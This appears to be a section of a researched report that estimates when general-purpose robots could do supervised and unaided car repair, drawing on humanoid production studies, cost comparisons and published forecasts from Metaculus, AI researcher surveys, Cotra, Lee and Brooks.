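*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) examines how quickly factories could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, without predicting that this will happen. It estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because the numbers are small and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

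If the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids this year. That is 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025, which means shipments are doubling about every seven months, close to the trend.

Denain and Rivière studied how output of complicated products changed when wars suddenly increased demand for them. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the shock.

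| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small remote-piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

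In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière apply this increase to a scenario in which demand jumps at the end of 2027, when companies would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, output would reach 10 to 30 million a year.

They then checked this against what factories need. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

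Most parts, including cameras, batteries and bearings, are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the study's typical humanoid uses six, so the world can currently build at most 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of cycloidal reducers gives the same limit. Tesla's planned line would need twice that capacity, and Denain and Rivière warn that more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

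They expect suppliers to expand, and think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable after such a shock. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. The study doesn't account for robots helping to build more robots, which could speed up production later.

A repair robot without legs might avoid some of this shortage, because planetary reducers go mainly into joints that carry weight, such as the thighs. Factories already produce about 570,000 robot arms a year. That output has doubled only about every eight years, mostly because demand has grown slowly.

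### How many robots garages would need

A repair robot that worked 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, at a third of a person's speed, would do 2,000 hours of a mechanic's work, or about one full-time job. Doing the work of all 805,600 American mechanics would take about 840,000 such robots, or 2.8 million if they worked at a tenth of a person's speed.

American garages would have to compete with warehouses, factories and homes for those robots. If they got 5% of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, reaching 840,000 would take 6 to 11 years. Production affects how quickly robots spread, but it hardly matters for the three milestones, because a few robots in a few garages could pass them.

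### Investors' forecasts

Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank made this forecast for investors, and its 2026 figure already looks too high. By Counterpoint's count, companies would have to ship about 52,000 humanoids in the last quarter of 2026 to reach it, more than three times as many as in the third. If the year ends at 54,000, shipments would have to grow by about 117% a year to reach 1.2 million in 2030, rather than the 86% the bank projects.

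The market research company IDTechEx expects much slower growth, to nearly 1.8 million humanoids a year by 2036 across the car industry, logistics and homes (Moore, 2026, *Automotive Manufacturing Expected to Fuel Humanoid Robot Growth*). Neither forecast mentions garages.

### What a robot costs

In the table, the G1 and 1X prices and the costs of making humanoids come from Lichtenberg, the H2 price comes from *Media Monitor*, and the average selling prices come from Moore.

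| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unitree G1, a small humanoid | $13,500 |
| 1X's home humanoid | $499 a month to rent |
| Unitree H2, a full-size humanoid | $29,900 |
| Parts for a Chinese-made humanoid, 2025 | $35,000 |
| The same parts in 2030 (forecast) | Under $17,000 |
| Building a Western humanoid at the pilot stage | $90,000 to $100,000 |
| Average selling price, 2024 | $114,700 |
| Average selling price, 2030 (forecast) | $37,000 |

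Tesla plans to lease its robots instead of selling them, and Musk expects the cost of building one to fall from about $30,000 to $20,000, according to *Себестоимость Tesla Optimus планируют снизить до $20 000* (2026). Neither amount includes the tools, force sensors and software a repair robot would need.

### Comparing a robot with a technician, hour by hour

To compare a robot with a technician on $24 an hour, divide its yearly cost by the amount of a mechanic's work it does in a year:

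$$c = \frac{P/L + U}{H \times s}$$

Here $P$ is the robot's price, $L$ is its life in years, $U$ is its yearly upkeep cost, $H$ is its working hours a year, and $s$ is its speed compared with a person's. The result $c$ is the cost of work that would take a technician one hour.

The next table compares two robots. The cheap one costs $37,000, lasts five years and needs annual upkeep of 10% of its price. The expensive one costs $100,000, lasts three years and needs annual upkeep of 20%. The prices come from the table above, but the lifetimes, upkeep and working hours are assumptions.

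| Robot and hours worked a year | At a person's speed | At a third | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, 6,000 hours | $2 | $6 | $19 |
| Cheap, 2,000 hours | $6 | $17 | $56 |
| Expensive, 6,000 hours | $9 | $27 | $89 |
| Expensive, 2,000 hours | $27 | $80 | $267 |

The cheap robot does the work for less than the $24 wage at a third of a person's speed, even if it works only one shift a day. At a tenth of a person's speed, it has to work day and night to do so. The expensive robot is competitive only if it works nearly as fast as a person or runs almost all the time. IDTechEx reaches a similar conclusion for factories. It expects humanoids to cost less than $5 an hour to run by about 2030 where they are used heavily, but says places that use them less may struggle to get the same benefit.

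A slow robot also occupies the bay for longer. Suppose a bay costs $10 an hour in the daytime and nothing at night, when it would otherwise stand empty. A job that takes a technician an hour then costs $34 in total. The cheap robot, working at a third of a person's speed, does the same job for about $47 if it works only by day. If it works 20 hours a day, only a third of its hours are in the daytime, and the cost falls to about $16.

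A robot can run at night only if someone is there to help or it can safely stop until morning. Paying one person $24 an hour to watch a single robot through the night would add about $48 to the $16, making the robot far more expensive than a technician. The person would have to watch at least three robots to bring the cost below $34. Large garages could arrange this, but many small ones do not have enough bays.

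The robot's lifetime is the least certain number. According to Lambert, Musk told investors that Tesla still has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. He said the hands are the main problem, because fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but can't heal like skin. If rust and brake dust destroyed a $2,000 pair of hands every month, the cost of running the cheap robot at a third of a person's speed would rise from $6 to about $18, even if it worked day and night.

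A robot that only helps a technician needs to do much less to be worth its rent. 1X rents out its home humanoid for $499 a month, and a year's rent equals a technician's pay for about 250 hours, or one hour per working day. That robot is for housework, but a stronger one at a similar rent could pay for itself by saving the technician that hour through carrying wheels, fetching parts and cleaning up.

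## When it might happen: the forecasts

At these prices, many garages would buy a robot that could do the work, but nobody seems to have published a serious forecast of when they will be able to buy one. The opinions that mention car repair have no dates. One contributor to *Will AI robots eventually fix cars?* expected car repair to be among the last jobs in the car industry that AI takes over, long after car building, because carmakers have the money to invest in factory robots.

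Forecasters have given dates for related tasks, such as building a computer, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and wiring a house. Any date for car repair has to be inferred from these forecasts, so their exact conditions matter as much as their dates.

### Robots that build, clean and cook

Metaculus is a website that combines people's forecasts of dates and probabilities. When it gives a date for an event, the combined forecast is a 50% chance that the event will happen by then.

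The forecasting question closest to a mechanic's work is Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* on their own. In June 2026 the forecast was 13 August 2030, from only 19 forecasters. They thought the need for precise work on several components at once could delay it, and standard parts could bring it sooner. Cars are less standardized than computers, whose connectors follow industry standards. A computer's parts are also new, and its screws need very little force. A general-purpose robot that cannot assemble a computer on an open bench is unlikely to manage brake pads in a wheel arch, so the forecast is a rough earliest date for supervised general repair. Because the robot must also be on sale, forecasters probably expect a laboratory to succeed before 2030. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence early in 2026, no robot had attempted the whole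 task.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) includes a mechanical test. Using suitable robot hardware, the system must follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car. It must also pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. One success at each test is enough.

The forecast date has moved back and forth. In February 2025 it was April 2030, based on 1,499 forecasters. By October 2025 it was June 2033, according to the listing beside a related question by Anthony (2020), with a 25% chance of it happening before October 2028 and a 25% chance of it happening after June 2045. In late July 2026, Metaculus' own list of questions on general AI gave October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Assembling a model car requires careful handling of many small parts, but the parts are clean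 and made to fit, and one success would not show that a robot is reliable. The date is therefore some guide to when a capable prototype might exist, but a poor guide to when garages could use one.

Questions about housework involve more variety. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) concerns a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy unassisted. In October 2025, 18 forecasters put it at July 2041. The same page listed two other forecasts:

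- Machines match a kindergartner at building with LEGO: March 2027, from 219 forecasters.
- A reliable, general household robot: August 2032, from 53 forecasters, with a 50% chance that it falls between April 2029 and June 2038.

The nappy-changing robot is forecast to arrive nine years after the household robot, although changing nappies is housework. One explanation is that dropping a baby is far more serious than dropping a plate. Brake repair is closer to nappy changing in this respect, because a mistake can injure or kill someone. Brakes do, however, stay still during the work, unlike a baby.

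On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* stood in November 2025 at a 53% chance of such a robot before 2030. The Metaculus forecast from a month earlier implies about 30%. The two questions may set different standards for "reliable", which would explain part of the gap.

The closest forecasting question to running a garage is Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, which covers any kitchen and has a deadline of 2030. In July 2025, 302 forecasters gave it a 26% chance. A copy of the question on Manifold, with the same title, specifies that a robot must cook at least twenty non-trivial dishes, in at least three kitchens it did not see in training, and fail no more than 1% of the time.

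That is a demanding standard. If the robot cooked all twenty dishes in each of the three kitchens without a failure, those 60 successes would show only that its failure rate was probably below 5%, by the rule of three. It would need about 300 successes in a row to show a rate below 1%. The robot cook has to be more reliable than a robot doing supervised general repair, which may get 12% of its repairs wrong and call for help on one job in five. But the cook doesn't have to deal with parts that have rusted in place for ten years, as a repair robot might.

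In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. In autumn 2025, the forecast was between 42% and 45%. Unitree's G1 already costs less than $20,000, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether such a robot will be able to learn from video. A cheap robot that could do so would help supervised general repair spread once some robot could do it.

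Small groups of forecasters can produce doubtful figures. In October 2025, the combined answer of 23 people to Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Bank of America's forecast implies only about 2.4 million humanoids for all purposes from 2026 to 2030, if sales grow smoothly.

### What AI researchers expect

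The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to its October 2023 survey. The survey asked when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task.

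One of the tasks was to wire a house. Electricians, like mechanics, work with tools in awkward places and make connections that have to be right, although a new house has no old wiring to undo. The researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks, including folding laundry, at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues chart house wiring separately, with later milestones such as replacing surgeons and solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, so its forecast date is probably after the mid-2030s. "Feasible" means that a laboratory could build it, so the forecast is for a prototype.

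The researchers answered two broader questions that cover everything a mechanic does. The first was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which they saw a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
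| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time, yet the answers in 2023 were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that before answering the occupations question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job like plumbing first may well lead people to give a later date.

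Part of the gap might also be reasonable, because people who think about tasks one at a time may overlook how small failure rates add up over a whole job, such as the thirty steps of the brake job. But this would hardly account for 69 years.

"Every task" literally includes loosening a seized caliper bolt, so machines could do unaided general repair by the time either event happened. The survey therefore gives two latest dates for the third milestone, 2047 and 2116. Smaller changes in wording also shifted the answers. The 50% point was 34 years away when the survey asked for the probability that machines could do all tasks by certain years, but 17 years away when it asked for the year at which the probability would reach certain levels.

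The sample has limits too. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 15% of the researchers it reached replied; 1,714 answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their own field. Most of the researchers work on software, so they have no special knowledge of gearboxes or robot fingertips.

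### Ten years or fifty

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when a more extreme event might happen. Cotra calls it self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep themselves running and growing if every human died. She thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, by about 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, or about 2076, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens (both give these figures in the same conversation).

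They disagree mainly about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly the robots' "brains", as it was for self-driving cars, and that general AI progress will improve them. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with special methods, but later models learned coding, essay writing and conversation at around the same time because they trained on a broad mixture of data. Cotra expects physical skills to develop the same way, in which case robots would not need a separate breakthrough for each trade.

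Lee thinks robot bodies are also far behind. Current humanoids are much worse than people at handling objects, and he worries even more about durability. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however clever it is. He compares the problem to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch, which nobody knows how to do, even though aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways.

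Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate production if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs would then fall predictably, but not that repair costs would. Companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in about 11 years. At the recent pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take about six. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots.

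They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating such work is profitable. The incentive is weaker in car repair, where the unwritten knowledge is spread among hundreds of thousands of mechanics and each piece saves a few dollars.

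Self-sufficient AI would need to do something close to general repair without human help, because mining trucks break down. But an AI civilisation could use a few standard vehicles and scrap the ones that failed, while a garage has to take whatever customers bring in. Cotra's probability also covers a route without ordinary robots, in which a far more intelligent AI designs tiny machines that copy themselves, so part of it is unrelated to mechanical repair.

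Although Lee has a long timeline for self-sufficiency, he expects useful robots sooner. He predicts that specialised machines will do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, much as an operator now works beside a tyre machine. Supervised general repair, in which a mechanic takes the awkward jobs, is consistent with both of their views.

Both said what would change their minds. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated, and wants to track how fast robot hands improve. Lee would expect an earlier one if humanoids became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even with poor hands. The evidence so far is mixed. Humanoid shipments have more than tripled in a year, but the robots are mostly used to greet visitors. Musk has also admitted that Tesla must stop Optimus from wearing out after a month, which supports Lee's worry.

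### Brooks's dates and his record

Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he lists dexterous robot hands as generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, adding "I hope!" He made a gloomier prediction in 2025 and repeats it in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

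Brooks is comparing robots' hands with human hands, and he adds that their dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic. For many steps, a garage robot could compensate with special tools. Brooks sees large markets for grippers designed for particular kinds of object, such as small mechanical parts. So supervised general repair could arrive before 2036 even if he is right about hands. Unaided general repair would then be very unlikely by that date, because nobody has designed tools for a mechanic's rarest jobs.

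Brooks thinks his record is good and his predictions, if anything, too optimistic. He had expected more progress by now on robots that help elderly people out of bed or carry parcels into houses. He was too pessimistic about, among other things, the rocket company SpaceX, whose Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, and large language models, though he did predict that something new and big would emerge in AI no earlier than 2023.

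He scores his own predictions, however, and many of his dates take the form "no earlier than", which can be wrong only if something happens sooner. If dexterous hands appeared in 2060, "no earlier than 2030" would still count as correct. His record is therefore good evidence that robots rarely arrive before he expects, but much weaker evidence of how long they take after that.

Brooks also has general rules for how long technologies take. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* allows 10 to 20 years for a new research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to come into wide use, and hardware needs longer. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he gives an example from his own work. A contribution he made 40 years ago to the mapping methods behind today's mobile robots took 30 years to start becoming practical.

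The dates these rules give depend on the starting year. Robots that learn from broad data go back to about 2023, when RT-2 appeared. Counting from then would put solid demonstrations between 2033 and 2043. But Brooks was building humanoids in 1992, and anyone who counts from that year could say that the demonstrations are overdue. When a reader suggested that technologies now spread faster than they used to, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake in all of his examples.

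### Dates from robot builders

Robot builders have not given a date for car repair either, but some have made large claims about other work. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who said the robots would be in 10% of American households, or roughly 13 million homes, by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible worldwide, for all uses, only by the end of 2030, even after a sudden jump in demand.

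Several other builders tried to lower expectations in a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025, which Brooks quotes. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

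Musk's dates have a poor record. Tesla has already pushed Optimus deliveries back to late 2027. SpaceX said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022; Brooks allowed four more years, and has since conceded that this was still far too optimistic. Forecasters have learned to discount such dates. In November 2025 the page for Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024) showed an 18% chance that Tesla could mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. On a related question, 161 forecasters put the sale of the robots to American consumers at May 2029.

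Car service has its own example in RoboTire, whose production target was many times higher than the handful of systems it installed.

### Which way forecasters have erred

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software. The median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

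Robot demonstrations have beaten expectations too, including Holson's for his household challenges and Goldberg's for light bulbs.

Self-driving taxis, delivery robots and tyre machines, by contrast, have been slower to become common than people expected after seeing them work, and some never did. Researchers' forecasts have also moved in both directions between surveys. For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, the 2023 forecasts were later.

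If this pattern holds for car repair, a video of a robot changing a set of brake pads will appear sooner than most forecasts suggest, but garages will then wait longer for such robots than they expect from the video.

### What the forecasts imply for each milestone

| Forecast | Date or chance | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Robots on sale that build a computer | August 2030 | Supervised general repair, as an early limit |
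| General AI that assembles a model car | October 2032 | Supervised general repair, prototype only |
| Reliable household robot | August 2032 | Supervised general repair |
| Competent cook in any kitchen | 26% before 2030 | Supervised general repair, with stricter limits on errors |
| Wiring a house | Probably after the mid-2030s | Supervised general repair, prototype only |
| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video | 74% before 2030 | How fast supervised general repair spreads |
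| Dexterous hands, Brooks | 2030 to 2040 | Supervised and unaided general repair |
| Cotra on self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by about 2036 | Unaided general repair |
| Machines better at all tasks | 2047 | Unaided general repair, as a latest date |
| Lee on self-sufficient AI | About 2076 | Unaided general repair |
| Machines better at all occupations | 2116 | Unaided general repair, as a latest date |

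These forecasts don't help date the first milestone, the automated service bay, because they all concern machines that can do many kinds of work. The tyre machines are better evidence. SmartBay is close enough to the milestone that its next version could take over most of the operator's steps, and a station that passes the test by about 2029 seems possible. If tyre robots keep failing as businesses, the remaining work may go unfunded until the mid-2030s. Both dates are our own inference.

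### An estimate in three stages

The time until robots do a noticeable share of car repair is the sum of three stages:

$$T = T_{\text{prototype}} + T_{\text{reliability}} + T_{\text{spread}}$$

The first stage ends when a general-purpose robot in a laboratory can do the brake-pad job for one wheel on ten-year-old cars, succeeding without help in half its attempts. The second ends when a robot passes the test for supervised general repair. The third ends when such robots do a tenth of the work of American mechanics. That would take about 84,000 robots working 20 hours a day at a third of a person's speed.

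The table counts from the end of 2026. We inferred the years from the forecasts and precedents, and nobody has published them as a forecast of car repair.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2 years | 14 years |
| Reliability | 3 years | 8 years |
| Spread | 4 years | 12 years |
| Supervised general repair arrives | End of 2031 | End of 2048 |
| Robots do a tenth of the work | End of 2035 | End of 2060 |

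For the prototype, the fast case assumes that companies keep teaching robots new tasks as quickly as they did in the household challenges, and that existing grippers, special tools and touch sensors are good enough for the sixteen steps that no robot has yet demonstrated. The slow case assumes that the job must wait for dexterous hands, which Brooks hopes to see by 2040.

The fast figure for reliability starts from Karpathy's march of nines. If the prototype notices 90% of its failures and retries those steps once, it finishes half its one-wheel jobs when it gets about 11% of steps wrong at the first attempt. To return no more than 12% of cars with a missed mistake after a job on both front wheels, it has to reduce that to about 2.3%. The time this takes is

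$$y \times \log_{10}\frac{11}{2.3} \approx 0.68\,y$$

where $y$ is the number of years per nine. Karpathy's team took between 1.7 and 2.5 years for each, so the improvement would take between one and two years. The fast case adds a little over a year for the other nineteen common jobs and the three-month test. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the robot learns most of those jobs at the same time as brakes.

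The slow figure comes from self-driving cars. Brooks first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's taxis in 2012, and it took him onto a freeway and safely back to the office. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix eight years later.

In the fast case, garages would have 84,000 robots in just over a year if they got 5% of an output of 1.5 million humanoids a year, so supply is not the main limit on the last stage. The rest of that stage allows time for insurers to gather claims data, garages to find out whether the robots are profitable, and somebody to set up a repair service for the robots. The slow case is Lee's upper figure of 20 years from prototype to mass use, minus the eight years for reliability.

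A middle case can use the Metaculus forecast of a reliable household robot in August 2032 as a stand-in for the prototype, though a rough one, since a household robot needs little strength. If the other two stages take the midpoints of their ranges, 5.5 and 8 years, supervised general repair would arrive in early 2038 and robots would do a tenth of the work by 2046.

The length of the prototype stage affects the result most. The table shows how the slow case changes if one stage at a time takes as long as in the fast case.

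| Stage that goes fast | Supervised general repair | A tenth of the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2048 | 2060 |
| Prototype | 2036 | 2048 |
| Reliability | 2043 | 2055 |
| Spread | 2048 | 2052 |

The length of the prototype stage depends mostly on whether Brooks's objection about touch is right. If robots can learn to seat springs and free seized bolts with their current sensors, the fast figure is realistic. If they need a new kind of hand first, a better AI model would help only by designing that hand.

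The stages could also overlap if a maker followed Goldberg's advice and sold a robot for tyres and wheels while it learned to work on brakes. This would shorten the slow case more than the fast one.

Unaided general repair would take longer. The three-month test for supervised general repair can show only that dangerous mistakes are rarer than about 1 in 110. Reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about two more nines of reliability, or three to five years at Karpathy's pace. With another year for the test, the fast case gives about 2036, the same year as Cotra's forecast. The slow case is based on Waymo, whose cars still rely on remote staff 17 years after Google started the project. Allowing 20 years after supervised general repair gives the late 2060s. That is still earlier than Lee's median for self-sufficient AI, which makes sense because a civilisation of robots would have to do much more than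 fix cars.
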